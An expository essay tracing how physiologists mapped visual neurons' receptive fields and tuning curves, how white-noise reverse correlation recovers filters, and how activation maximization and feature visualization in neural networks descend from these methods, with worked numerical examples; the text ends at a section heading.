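# From receptive fields and tuning curves to feature visualization in neural networks

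## Mapping the light patterns that drive a visual neuron, 1938–1968

Receptive fields, tuning curves and feature visualizations describe a single neuron, or a single element of an artificial neural network, by the inputs that excite it. Neuroscientists developed receptive fields and tuning curves by showing an animal's eye many patterns of light and recording which ones changed a neuron's firing. In feature visualization, a machine learning researcher has a computer synthesize an image that strongly excites a chosen element of a network, then inspects the image for clues to what the element does. Both practices assume that the inputs that excite a neuron are a good guide to its function. Physiologists who studied the visual system between 1938 and 1968 supplied much of the vocabulary for this kind of description, and they ran into several of its difficulties almost immediately.

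### Biological neurons and artificial units

A neuron signals by sending spikes, which are brief electrical pulses of nearly uniform size, along a fibre called its axon. Because spikes hardly vary in size, the strength of a stimulus is reflected in the firing rate, the number of spikes per second. In *The Neural Mechanisms of Vision* (1942), the American physiologist H. Keffer Hartline illustrated this with the horseshoe crab, whose optic nerve fibres come directly from light-sensitive cells in the eye. Brighter light on one of these cells made the spikes in its fibre more frequent but not larger.

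The mammalian visual system has more stages. Light acts first on the rods and cones of the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye. Their signals pass through intermediate cells to the ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Many of these axons end in the lateral geniculate body, a relay deep in the brain. Geniculate cells send axons to the striate cortex, also called the primary visual cortex. With a fine enough electrode, an experimenter can record from single cells at each stage.

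An artificial neuron, or unit, is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. The output, called the activation, is usually treated as the counterpart of a firing rate, although it is a single number without spikes or a time course. Training sets the weights. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, applies the same set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations called a channel. Researchers often treat a whole channel as one unit and reduce its grid to a single number, for example by averaging.

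Machine-learning researchers use "receptive field" narrowly, for the patch of the input image that can affect a unit's activation. They can calculate it from the network's design alone. If every unit in the first two layers has a 3×3 grid of weights, a first-layer unit depends on 3×3 pixels and a second-layer unit on 5×5. Researchers can't tell from the patch's size which patterns inside it raise the activation. Physiologists had to find the region by experiment, and they soon used the term in a way that included the pattern as well.

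### Receptive fields in the retina

Hartline introduced the receptive field into the study of the retina in 1938, with recordings from frogs. He opened the frog's eye, removed the cornea and lens, and teased apart the thin layer of nerve fibres on the surface of the retina until he had a strand with only one active fibre. Then he moved a small spot of light across the retina and marked where it made the fibre fire. He defined a ganglion cell's receptive field as the region of retina whose light-sensitive cells have connections that converge on that cell. In practice, he charted the region where the spot produced spikes, usually about one square millimetre in the frog.

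The effects of light added up across a fibre's receptive field, so light too weak to fire the cell from any one place could still contribute to a response. For one fibre, Hartline divided the field into 25 small squares and lit them faintly, one at a time. Two squares produced one spike each and the other 23 produced none. Lighting the nine central squares together produced six spikes, and lighting all 25 produced 18.

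Some of Hartline's fibres fired for as long as the light shone, some fired briefly when it came on and again when it went off, and some fired only when it went off. Each frog fibre showed essentially one of these patterns wherever in its field the spot fell. In 1953 Stephen Kuffler's *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina* showed that in the cat, a single cell's pattern could change with the position of the spot. Working with intact eyes, Kuffler passed an electrode through the wall of the eye until its tip rested on a ganglion cell, and projected small spots onto the retina around it. In one cell, a spot 0.2 mm across at the centre of the field produced an "on" response, a burst of spikes during the light. When he moved the same spot 0.5 mm away, the cell fired only after the light went off. At a position in between, it did both. Other cells had the opposite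 layout, with an "off" centre and an "on" surround.

Centre and surround also worked against each other. Kuffler placed one spot in a cell's "on" centre and another 0.6 mm away in its "off" surround. When he flashed both together, the "off" response disappeared and the "on" response lost a few spikes. When he dimmed the central spot and brightened the outer one, the "on" response disappeared instead.

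Hartline mapped a receptive field by finding where light made a cell fire. This method would miss regions where light can only weaken the cell's response to light elsewhere. Kuffler therefore broadened the definition of the receptive field to include all areas with an excitatory or inhibitory effect on the ganglion cell, even remote ones that produce no spikes by themselves.

The extent of the field Kuffler mapped, and sometimes whether a surround was visible, depended on the lighting as well as the cell. In one cell, a spot five times as bright as the minimum needed at the electrode tip produced spikes only within a small area. The area was larger at 50 times the minimum, and at 500 times it had grown again on three sides but hardly at all on the fourth. This asymmetry suggested to Kuffler that scattered light was not the main cause of the growth. A brighter background shrank the field and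 suppressed the surround first, so some cells appeared to have only one kind of response until he dimmed the background or left the eye in darkness for several minutes. In another cell, he lowered the background from 19 to 4 metre-candles (a measure of illumination), changed nothing else, and an "on" response became an "on-off" one. The type of centre was a stable property of the cell, and no change of lighting converted an "on" centre into an "off" centre.

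### Slits and edges in the cortex

In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel extended the method from the retina to the cortex, using 24 anaesthetized cats. For much of the work, they projected spots and bars of light onto a screen facing the cat and marked on sheets of paper fixed to the screen the areas where light affected the cell. They recorded from several hundred cells but based their account on 45, each observed for two to nine hours.

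Most of these cells had excitatory and inhibitory areas, as retinal cells do, but the areas lay side by side instead of in rings. One cell had a narrow vertical excitatory strip with an inhibitory area on either side. A spot of light 1° of visual angle across excited the cell weakly when it fell on the strip. An 8° spot, large enough to cover the entire field, had no effect. A 1° by 8° vertical slit of light drove the cell strongly, but the same slit turned horizontal had no effect, although it crossed the place where the small spot had worked. Hubel and Wiesel explained all four results by the addition of effects within each area and cancellation between excitatory and inhibitory areas. The vertical slit worked because it filled the excitatory strip and missed the inhibitory areas, whereas the horizontal slit covered only a little of the strip and much more of the inhibitory areas.

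An artificial unit can reproduce the pattern. In an invented example, the unit has nine inputs in a 3×3 grid, where a lit pixel counts as 1 and a dark one as 0. Each pixel in the middle column has a weight of 2 and each pixel in the outer columns has a weight of −1, with b = 0 and negative sums set to zero. The central pixel alone produces an activation of 2. A vertical bar down the middle column produces 6. A horizontal bar produces −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and light on all nine pixels also produces 0. The resemblance is arithmetic and has limits, since the cat's cell fired when light on a flank went off and the unit has no equivalent of that. Some visual neurons also don't add up light so simply. According to *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells*, Enroth-Cugell and Robson sorted retinal ganglion cells into X cells, which sum influences from all parts of the field linearly,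 and Y cells, which do not.

Some cortical cells responded too weakly to small spots to be mapped with them, so Hubel and Wiesel varied the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus until they got a clear response. Other cells responded only to movement. This kind of search ends when the experimenter finds a stimulus that works well, so an untested stimulus might work better.

### Simple and complex cells

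The next study, Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), dealt mainly with the cells that could not be mapped with spots. Hubel and Wiesel classified 303 cortical cells as 233 simple and 70 complex. A simple cell met four conditions: its field had distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions; light summed within each region; the two kinds of region opposed each other; and experimenters could use a map of the regions to predict, at least roughly, the response to spots of other shapes, still or moving. The last condition is the most demanding, because the map must hold for stimuli that were not used to make it. The count of simple cells is uncertain, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the 233 mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that closer work might have shown some of them to be complex.

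The prediction failed for complex cells. One such cell did not respond to small round spots or slits. It fired when a vertical edge with its brighter side on the left appeared anywhere within a region about 16° long. If the brighter side was on the right, the cell fired when the light went off. Light over the whole field had no effect. No arrangement of fixed "on" and "off" areas can produce these responses, because the same point on the retina would have to be excitatory for one position of the edge and inhibitory for another.

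Hubel and Wiesel proposed a hierarchy to account for both simple and complex cells. In their scheme, several geniculate cells with "on" centres in a straight row all excite one cortical cell. That cell would have a long, narrow "on" region and respond best to a slit lying along the row, which makes it a simple cell. Many simple cells with the same orientation but slightly different field positions then excite one complex cell. A correctly oriented edge would drive some of these simple cells wherever it fell in the complex cell's field, and they would drive the complex cell. A small spot would excite each simple cell only weakly, which explains why mapping a complex cell with spots reveals so little. The complex cell would thus be selective for orientation, like the simple cells that feed it, but not for exact position.

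Hubel and Wiesel inferred this wiring from the shapes of the fields and from the way cells with the same orientation cluster in the cortex. They did not trace the connections, and they called their diagrams "obviously tentative". Six years later, in *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex* (1968), they reported simple and complex cells in monkeys as well and described the hierarchy as "possibly over-simplified". The first step of the hierarchy remains in dispute. In *Subcortical orientation biases explain orientation selectivity of visual cortical cells* (2015), Vidyasagar, Jayakumar and colleagues silenced the cat's cortex with drugs and examined the fibres that enter it from below. They argue that these fibres already respond somewhat better to some orientations than to others, and that the cortex builds its selectivity on this bias. The dispute is about how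 cells acquire their receptive fields and does not affect the descriptions of the fields or of the orientations that drive the cells.

Complex cells also required a change of method. Without a usable spot map, experimenters could describe a cell only by the most effective stimulus they had found through trial and error. Hubel and Wiesel warned that this could over- or underestimate how complicated the best stimulus is. They would have recorded one cell as nearly unresponsive if they had tested it only with projected shapes. It responded weakly to a projected dark horizontal bar and not at all to the other shapes, but it fired vigorously to a piece of black tape held against the bright screen, presumably because scattered light from the projector had reduced the contrast of the projected bar.

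### Tuning curves

A neuron's preferred stimulus is the one that produces the strongest response among those tried. A tuning curve shows how the response changes as one property of the stimulus varies and the others stay constant. To measure orientation tuning, experimenters usually sweep a bar, or a pattern of light and dark stripes, across the receptive field at a series of angles and record the response at each. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* reports that experimenters have found orientation selectivity in the visual cortex of every mammal examined. Researchers have since drawn tuning curves for units in artificial neural networks as well.

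Hubel and Wiesel at first described tuning in words and sample records. In 1962 they reported that for many simple cells, rotating the stimulus more than 5–10° from the best angle greatly reduced or abolished the response. In 1968 they judged that they could specify the best orientation to within 5–10° for most monkey cells, compared with 10–15° in the cat. *An analysis of orientation selectivity in the cat's visual cortex* (1974) measured whole tuning curves from summed responses to a moving bar. These curves showed the width of a cell's tuning as well as its preferred orientation. Complex cells had slightly broader tuning than simple cells on average, and many simple cells that preferred angles close to horizontal or vertical had very narrow tuning.

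An invented neuron makes the difference concrete. Let θ₀ be its preferred angle, and let its firing rate at angle θ, in spikes per second, be

r(θ) = 2 + 40·exp(−(θ − θ₀)²/(2·20²))

for angles up to 90° on either side of θ₀. The 2 is the rate with no effective stimulus, the 40 is the most that orientation can add, and the 20 sets the width in degrees. The steepness of the curve is the size of its derivative, (d/10)·exp(−d²/800), where d is the distance from the preferred angle.

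| Distance from preferred angle | Firing rate (spikes/s) | Steepness (spikes/s per degree) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 42.0 | 0 |
| 10° | 37.3 | 0.88 |
| 20° | 26.3 | 1.21 |
| 40° | 7.4 | 0.54 |
| 60° | 2.4 | 0.07 |

The curve's width is realistic. It loses half of its 40-spike rise at 23.5° from the peak. *Selectivity for orientation and direction of motion of single neurons* reports a mean half-width of 20.6° for 277 cells in the cat's striate cortex, with a range from 3.8° to 58°.

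The curve is flat at the preferred angle and steepest exactly 20° from it, where the second derivative of r(θ) passes through zero. If the bar turns from 0° to 5° away from the preferred angle, the rate drops by about 1.2 spikes per second, a change that ordinary variation between trials could easily hide. If it turns from 20° to 25° away, the rate drops by about 6. For small changes in orientation, this neuron's firing is therefore most informative on the flanks of the curve, where the rate is well below its maximum. The preferred angle and peak rate do not determine the rest of the curve. A second neuron with the same preferred angle and peak, but a width of 5° instead of 20°, would fire at about 2 spikes per second where the first fires at 26.

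Even with the full tuning curve, an observer cannot identify the stimulus from one neuron's firing rate. A rate of 26 spikes per second fits a bar 20° to either side of the preferred angle, and a fainter bar at the preferred angle might produce it too. Hartline had found the same ambiguity with colour in the horseshoe crab. Once he adjusted the brightness of lights of different wavelengths, a single fibre responded identically to them, and the lights could be told apart only by comparing fibres. Similarly, he wrote in a 1940 paper that a small spot of light on the frog's retina excited many fibres with overlapping receptive fields, and that the distribution of activity among them was characteristic of the spot's location.

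A tuning curve also depends on the experimenter thinking of the right property to vary. Hubel and Wiesel classed 53 of 272 cells in the macaque cortex as hypercomplex, meaning that the response fell sharply when a line extended beyond a certain length. They suspected that the true share was higher, because in their early monkey experiments they had not known that such cells existed and so had not systematically varied the line's length. An orientation curve from one of those sessions could have been accurate at every angle and still have missed that a shorter line would drive the cell far better. Random stimuli later let experimenters begin without choosing one property in advance.

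## Recovering a neuron's filter from random stimuli

An experimenter who works with spots, bars or stripes has time to vary only a few of their properties. Ten values each of orientation, length, width, speed, brightness and colour make a million combinations. *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli* (Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues, 2004) points out that there is also no systematic way to know beforehand which properties matter for a given cell.

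White-noise methods use randomly generated stimuli. A typical visual stimulus is a flickering grid of squares, like the "snow" on an untuned television, with the brightness of each square drawn independently at each moment. Noise is "white" when its values at different places and times are uncorrelated. Hardly any of these patterns will match the cell's preferred one, but among tens of thousands, some will come close enough to produce spikes, and the experimenter can work out what those patterns have in common. Sharpee (2013), in *Computational Identification of Receptive Fields*, gives a rule of thumb: about 10,000 stimuli yield about 1,000 spikes, enough to map a cell's preferences at about 100 points. Because the stimuli aren't tailored to a particular cell, the same sequence can be used for many cells recorded at once.

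De Boer and Kuyper introduced the method to neuroscience in 1968, in the study of hearing. Marmarelis and Naka applied white noise to the catfish retina in 1972. According to *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology* (Ringach and Shapley, 2004), Erich Sutter gave one of the first demonstrations in the visual cortex in 1975. He recorded the positions of a dot on an oscilloscope screen on one tape and the cell's responses on another. He then played the tapes back with a delay of a few milliseconds between them and had each spike trigger a camera, so that the photographic film added up the stimuli that had come just before spikes. For a simple cell in the cat, the result showed the elongated "on" and "off" areas that Hubel and Wiesel had mapped with spots.

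The method is called "reverse correlation" because the analyst starts from each spike and looks back at the stimulus that preceded it. Starting from each stimulus and looking at the response that followed would give the same sum, but it would take longer, because a cell is silent most of the time and the silent moments add nothing to the sum.

### The spike-triggered average

Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, divides the recording into short time bins. The number of spikes in bin t is fₜ. The stimulus sₜ is a list of all the brightness values shown during a window just before t, each measured as a deviation from the average brightness, so that mid-grey counts as 0. The window has to be at least as long as the period over which light can affect the cell. The list can be long: a display with 256 pixels, three colours and a window of 15 bins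 has 256 × 3 × 15 = 11,520 entries. The spike-triggered average, or STA, is

a = Σ sₜfₜ / Σ fₜ

The spike-triggered average is the mean of the stimuli that preceded spikes, where a stimulus followed by two spikes counts twice. The formula works equally well with firing rates in place of spike counts. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, a study of a simulated visual cortex, averages 100,000 white-noise images, weighted by each model cell's firing rate.

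Each stimulus covers a stretch of time, so the STA is a sequence of frames. In one "on"-centre ganglion cell from a macaque, the frame 45 ms before the spike had a bright centre with a weak dark ring around it, much like what Kuffler had found in the cat using small spots of light. Frames from more than about 200 ms before the spike were uniformly grey, so light at those times had no measurable relation to the cell's firing.

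### Why the average recovers the filter

To say what the STA measures, Chichilnisky needs a model of the cell:

R(s) = N(w·s)

Here R(s) is the average number of spikes that follow stimulus s. The list w, often called the cell's filter, holds one weight for each entry of the stimulus, and w·s is the sum of each entry times its weight. N is any fixed function that turns this sum into a firing rate, so it can include a threshold or a ceiling. An artificial unit has the same form, with its constant b absorbed into N. The model ignores the effect of a cell's own recent spikes. Real neurons pause after a spike before they can fire again, but Chichilnisky considers the omission reasonable if the pause is short compared with a time bin.

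The proof that a is proportional to w uses a symmetry. Suppose that all stimuli of the same length are equally likely, where "length" means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This holds if each entry is an independent draw from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. Over a long recording, the STA approaches

a = (1/⟨f⟩) Σ s P(s) N(w·s)

where P(s) is the probability of showing s and ⟨f⟩ is the mean spike count per bin. Any stimulus s has a part that lies along w and a part at right angles to it. Let s* be the stimulus with the same part along w and the opposite part at right angles. The two have the same length, so they are equally likely. They also have the same weighted sum, so they produce the same average response. They therefore enter the formula with equal weight, their right-angle parts cancel, and what remains is a multiple of w. Every stimulus has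 such a partner, so the whole sum is a multiple of w. The shape of N plays no part in the argument, provided that the multiples do not themselves add up to zero.

A display of two pixels, each either bright (+1) or dark (−1), is small enough to work through by hand. The four possible stimuli are equally likely, and the table gives the responses of three invented cells.

| Stimulus (s₁, s₂) | Rectifying cell: max(0, 2s₁ + s₂) | Threshold cell: 1 if 2s₁ + s₂ > 2.5, otherwise 0 | Squaring cell: (s₁ + s₂)² |
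|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **STA** | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

For the rectifying cell, the STA is [3·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1)]/4 = (1, 0.5), which is parallel to the true weights w = (2, 1). The threshold cell has the same weights, but its STA has equal values for the two pixels. The proof does not apply to this display because the partner of (1, 1) is the stimulus (1.4, 0.2), which never appears. The STA still recovers the direction of the rectifying cell's weights because max(0, x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The |x|/2 part is the same for a stimulus and its negative, so its contributions to the average cancel, leaving only the linear part.

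Experimenters use noise of this kind. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* describes a checkerboard of 150 by 200 squares, each black or white at random and redrawn 85 times a second. The error shrinks when a cell's weights are spread over many squares and frames, because a sum of many small independent terms is close to Gaussian even when the individual terms are not.

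Even an accurate STA may not be the cell's preferred stimulus, because it is a map of weights. The rectifying cell responds with 3 to the stimulus (1, 1) but would respond with 2.5 to its own STA, (1, 0.5). Among stimuli of equal length, a pattern parallel to w gives the strongest response as long as N keeps rising. Under a different limit, such as a maximum brightness for each pixel, another pattern can give a stronger response.

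Once the STA is known, N is easy to estimate. Chichilnisky computes a·sₜ for every time bin, groups bins with similar values, and averages the spike counts in each group. In the macaque ganglion cells, the resulting curve rose slowly at first and then more steeply. Without the model, one would have to measure a firing rate in every region of a space with thousands of dimensions, and no recording is long enough for that.

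### Cells whose average is blank

The squaring cell in the table responds strongly to two of the four stimuli, but they are opposites, so its STA is zero. Many complex cells in the visual cortex raise the same difficulty. In a standard model of these cells, a computer passes the stimulus through two filters, k₁ and k₂, and adds the squares of the results:

R(s) ∝ (k₁·s)² + (k₂·s)²

A stimulus and its negative always produce equal responses in this model, and the average is blank however long the recording.

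The spread of the stimuli that precede spikes still holds information about the filters. The spike-triggered covariance, or STC, is the matrix

C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (sᵢ − a)(sᵢ − a)ᵀ

where sᵢ is the stimulus before the i-th of n spikes. From C an analyst can calculate the variance of these stimuli in any direction and compare it with the variance of all the stimuli shown. The eigenvectors of C are the directions in which the variance is largest, smallest or otherwise stationary. Roughly speaking, a raised variance marks a direction that excites the cell and a lowered variance marks one that suppresses it.

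For the squaring cell, the stimuli before spikes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their variance along the direction (1, 1) is 2, compared with 1 for the full set, so the STC finds the direction that the STA missed. The variance along (1, −1) drops from 1 to 0, even though s₁ − s₂ has no effect on this cell. This apparent suppression is an artefact of the display. All four stimuli have the same length, so more variance in one direction means less in the other. With Gaussian pixels of variance 1, the variance before spikes would be 3 along (1, 1) and stay at 1 along (1, −1).

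*Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006) therefore calls for Gaussian stimuli for STC analysis, a stricter condition than the symmetry that suffices for the STA. Sharpee cites later work by Samengo and Gollisch that relaxes the condition to circular symmetry.

When Simoncelli and colleagues simulated the two-filter model of a complex cell, they found two directions with clearly raised variance. Experimenters have found similar pairs of directions in cortical cells of cats and monkeys. The two directions determine the plane that contains the two filters, but the filters could be any of many pairs in that plane.

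### Correlated and natural stimuli

Cells in the higher sensory areas often respond well only to natural stimuli, such as photographs or recorded sounds, which are far from white. Neighbouring points in a photograph, for example, tend to have similar brightness. Suppose two pixels still take the values +1 and −1 but now agree 90% of the time, so their correlation is 0.8. A cell that responds as max(0, s₁) fires only when the first pixel is bright. The second pixel then averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the STA is (1, 0.8). The STA gives weight to the second pixel even though that pixel has no influence on the cell, and a longer recording would not correct this.

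The usual correction is to multiply the STA by the inverse of the stimulus covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. In the example,

[1 0.8; 0.8 1]⁻¹ (1, 0.8)ᵀ = (1, 0)ᵀ

and the second pixel disappears from the map. Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons*, used this kind of correction with natural stimuli. Its drawback is that it amplifies noise. The correlated pixels have a variance of 1.8 along (1, 1) but only 0.2 along (1, −1), so the correction magnifies an error in the second direction nine times as much as an error in the first. Natural images contain little fine detail relative to broad patches of light and dark, and fine detail is where the errors grow. Analysts often set the poorly sampled components to zero, which reduces the noise but, as Sharpee warns, can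 bias the map.

The correction still leaves some bias because it deals with correlations between pairs of pixels, while the edges and objects in natural scenes create dependencies among many pixels at once. In *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) identify another source of bias, the asymmetric distribution of natural intensities around their mean, and develop a separate correction for it.

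A more general method searches for the direction v that carries the most information about the spikes. For each candidate v, the analyst computes x = v·s for every stimulus and compares the distribution of x before spikes with its distribution overall:

I(v) = ∫ P(x | spike) log₂[P(x | spike) / P(x)] dx

In the correlated example, the first pixel carries 1 bit per spike and the second carries 0.53, so the search favours the pixel that drives the cell. Sharpee calls the best v the maximally informative dimension. If the cell fits the model R(s) = N(w·s), this direction matches w even for natural stimuli. The method needs a lot of data, and searching for more than three or four directions at once is difficult in practice.

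The choice of random stimuli matters even without photographs. In 1987, Jones and Palmer flashed small bars at random places, so most of the field was blank at any moment. Ringach and Shapley note that this "sparse" noise and the dense flicker of a full grid give the same map for a linear cell but can give quite different maps for a nonlinear one. For example, one bright pixel on a grey background brings the weighted sum of the threshold cell in the table to at most 2, below its threshold of 2.5, so the cell would never fire in response to sparse noise of that kind.

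Talebi and Baker mapped simple cells in area 18, part of the visual cortex, using natural images, white noise and flashed bars. They then used the map from each stimulus set to predict responses to the others. According to *Natural vs. synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive fields* (2012), a summary of their study, the maps from natural images generalized best. This is a good reason to prefer natural images for prediction, though even the best map may only approximate a nonlinear cell.

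### The average as a gradient

The gradient of the response, ∇R(s), lists how fast the response rises as each pixel gets brighter. It points in the direction in which a small change to the stimulus s raises the response most steeply. For Gaussian white noise with mean zero and variance σ², the STA turns out to be proportional to the average of this gradient over all the stimuli. The probability density of the noise, p(s), is proportional to exp(−|s|²/2σ²), and differentiating it gives ∇p(s) = −s p(s)/σ². Hence

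E[s R(s)] = ∫ s R(s) p(s) ds = −σ² ∫ R(s) ∇p(s) ds = σ² ∫ p(s) ∇R(s) ds = σ² E[∇R(s)]

The third equality is integration by parts. It holds for any smooth response that doesn't grow explosively, because p(s) falls to almost nothing far from the centre. Dividing by the mean response gives the STA:

a = σ² E[∇R(s)] / E[R(s)]

For a cell that fits Chichilnisky's model, the gradient at every stimulus is w multiplied by the slope of N, so the average is a multiple of w. For the squaring cell, the gradient is 2(s₁ + s₂)·(1, 1). It points one way for half of the stimuli and the opposite way for the other half, so the average is zero. If the pixels are Gaussian but correlated, with covariance matrix C, the same derivation gives E[s R(s)] = C E[∇R(s)], so multiplying by the inverse of C corrects the map.

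In *Reverse correlation*, Mineault (2020) reaches this result from machine learning. Evolution strategies are optimization methods for functions whose derivatives are unavailable or impractical to compute. They score random variations on a current candidate, then use the score-weighted average of the variations to set the next move. With Gaussian variations, this average has the same formula as the response-weighted average of white-noise stimuli. An experimenter recording from a neuron could therefore use the response-weighted average to move a stimulus step by step towards stronger responses.

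Mineault also stresses that the centre, size and shape of the cloud of random stimuli are arbitrary, and that each can change the estimate. If the Gaussian noise for the squaring cell is centred on (1, 0) instead of grey, the average gradient becomes (2, 2) and the hidden direction appears. Movshon and colleagues did something similar with complex cells in 1978, when they kept one line in place and measured the effect of adding another. Mineault points out that a nonlinear cell with fixed properties could have different receptive fields for artificial and natural stimuli, because the two sets of stimuli average its gradient over different regions. Many researchers have reported such changes, and some have explained them by adaptation in the neurons, but a changed map is weak evidence of adaptation by itself.

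The two fields share a formula, but this is not evidence that the machine-learning methods came from neuroscience. Mineault calls the link "unexpected" and predicts that it will surprise people in both fields. With an artificial unit, a researcher can compute the gradient exactly at any image and change the image to follow it, without averaging over random stimuli.

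## Synthesizing images that excite artificial neurons, and tests of what they explain

A researcher can use the exact gradient of an artificial unit's activation to search directly for the unit's preferred stimulus. The researcher starts from any image, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named this search activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009).

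### Activation maximization

Erhan and colleagues looked for the input x that solves

x* = arg max a(x), subject to |x| = ρ

where a(x) is the activation, |x| is the length of the input as a list of numbers, and ρ is a fixed value. Without the limit on length, the search might never end, because raising the contrast of a good image would keep raising the activation. They took a(x) to be the weighted sum before the nonlinear function. For a unit in the first layer, this is

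a(x) = w·x + b = |w||x| cos θ + b

where θ is the angle between the input and the weights. Since |x| is fixed, only the angle can vary, and the activation peaks at θ = 0. The solution is x* = ρw/|w|, the unit's own weight vector, rescaled. With weights of (2, 1) and inputs of length 1, for example, the best input is (0.89, 0.45), which gives a weighted sum of 2.24. Two equally bright pixels, (0.71, 0.71), give 2.12.

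In the first layer, the search recovers only what a researcher could read from the weights. It is more useful in deeper layers, where no single list of weights over the pixels describes a unit. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, then repeatedly took a step along the gradient and rescaled the image to the average length of the training images, until the activation hardly rose. They did this for networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12×12-pixel patches of natural images, with nine random starts per unit. Even in the third layer, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a function built from several nonlinear layers could have many separate peaks. With 20×20-pixel patches, different starts no longer led to a single pattern.

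The invented squaring cell, with response (s₁ + s₂)², shows why multiple peaks matter. Its spike-triggered average is blank, but activation maximization finds either (0.71, 0.71) or (−0.71, −0.71), depending on the starting point. Both are correct, so an observer who sees only one will miss half of what excites the cell.

### The debt to neuroscience

Erhan and colleagues mention neuroscience only briefly. They compare their approach, including its limitations, to the study of individual neurons in the brain, and remark that some of their units resemble complex cells. They cite Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper on simple-cell receptive fields only as the source of their image patches, and do not cite Hubel and Wiesel. As far as they knew, activation maximization was new.

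*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), by Le, Ranzato and colleagues, gives clearer evidence of borrowing. They cite Hubel and Wiesel, and took inspiration from the conjecture that the brain has "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to one very specific kind of object. They credit the numerical search for an optimal stimulus to Erhan and colleagues and to a 2005 paper by Berkes and Wiskott on a model of complex cells. Le's web page *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* cites another Berkes and Wiskott paper, on interpreting quadratic functions as receptive fields. At least one influential group therefore drew on computational neuroscience for the method itself.

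Le and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Its best face unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". To check what the unit preferred, they collected the 48 test images that excited it most and synthesized an optimal image, and both methods showed faces. They warned that collecting images can pick up noise and that synthesis can get stuck at a local maximum.

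*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) traces the method back through Le to Erhan. The best-known later account, *Feature Visualization* by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), cites no neuroscience papers. But a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, opens with neuroscientists' search for preferred stimuli and Hubel and Wiesel's experiment. Because the survey was written ten years after Erhan's report, it is weak evidence about where the method came from, though it is good evidence that researchers saw the parallel with neuroscience by then.

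### The 2017 method

Olah and colleagues worked with GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. A neuron objective maximizes the activation at one position in a channel, while a channel objective maximizes the activations across all positions and so favors the same pattern anywhere in the image. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images. Other objectives target an entire layer or one of the network's output classes. For classes, they preferred to maximize the raw score rather than the final probability, because the search can raise a probability by suppressing the evidence for other classes.

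The basic search starts from random noise and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε∇a(xₜ)

where ε sets the size of the step. On its own, this produces an image dominated by fine, meaningless patterns that nevertheless excite the unit strongly. Olah and colleagues link these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small alterations that cause a network to misclassify them. They do not fully understand the cause, but part of it seems to be that many layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

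Much of the research on feature visualization has therefore been about regularization, meaning constraints that keep the image closer to a natural one. Olah and colleagues arrange the options on a spectrum:

| Constraint | Effect on the search | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any image can win | Fine noise dominates |
| Frequency penalty | Discourages rapid changes between neighbouring pixels | Also weakens real edges |
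| Random transformations | Favours images that still work when shifted, scaled or rotated | Gives only indirect control over realism |
| Learned prior | Restricts the search to images that a second model considers realistic | The second model may supply the details |
| Dataset examples | Restricts the search to existing images | Features that occur together are hard to separate |

A frequency penalty changes the objective to a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures the roughness of the image and λ sets the penalty's strength. The learned prior that Nguyen and colleagues describe is a generator network G, which turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search adjusts h to maximize a(G(h)). The pictures look much more natural, but a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

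Olah and colleagues mostly used random transformations. At each step they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5% either way, rotated it by up to 5°, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped the padding. Because the image keeps moving, an exact arrangement of pixels that excites the unit in only one position does little to raise its activation. They ran 2,560 steps for each image.

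Instead of adjusting pixels, they also adjusted the strengths of the waves that make up the image (its Fourier components), scaled so that each frequency would have equal energy in natural images. They removed the typical correlations between colours as well. If C is the covariance matrix of natural images, a plain gradient step in such decorrelated coordinates changes the pixels by εC∇a instead of ε∇a. For two pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, a gradient of (1, 0) gives a step proportional to (1, 0.8), so the second pixel brightens too, although its own gradient is zero. This helps the search because broad patterns grow faster than fine noise. The same factor C blurs a spike-triggered average made with correlated stimuli, and analysts try to remove it in that case. The change of coordinates does not move the peaks of a(x), but it can change which peak the search reaches. Olah and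 colleagues were unsure whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint.

### Diversity, and the dog that was mostly fur

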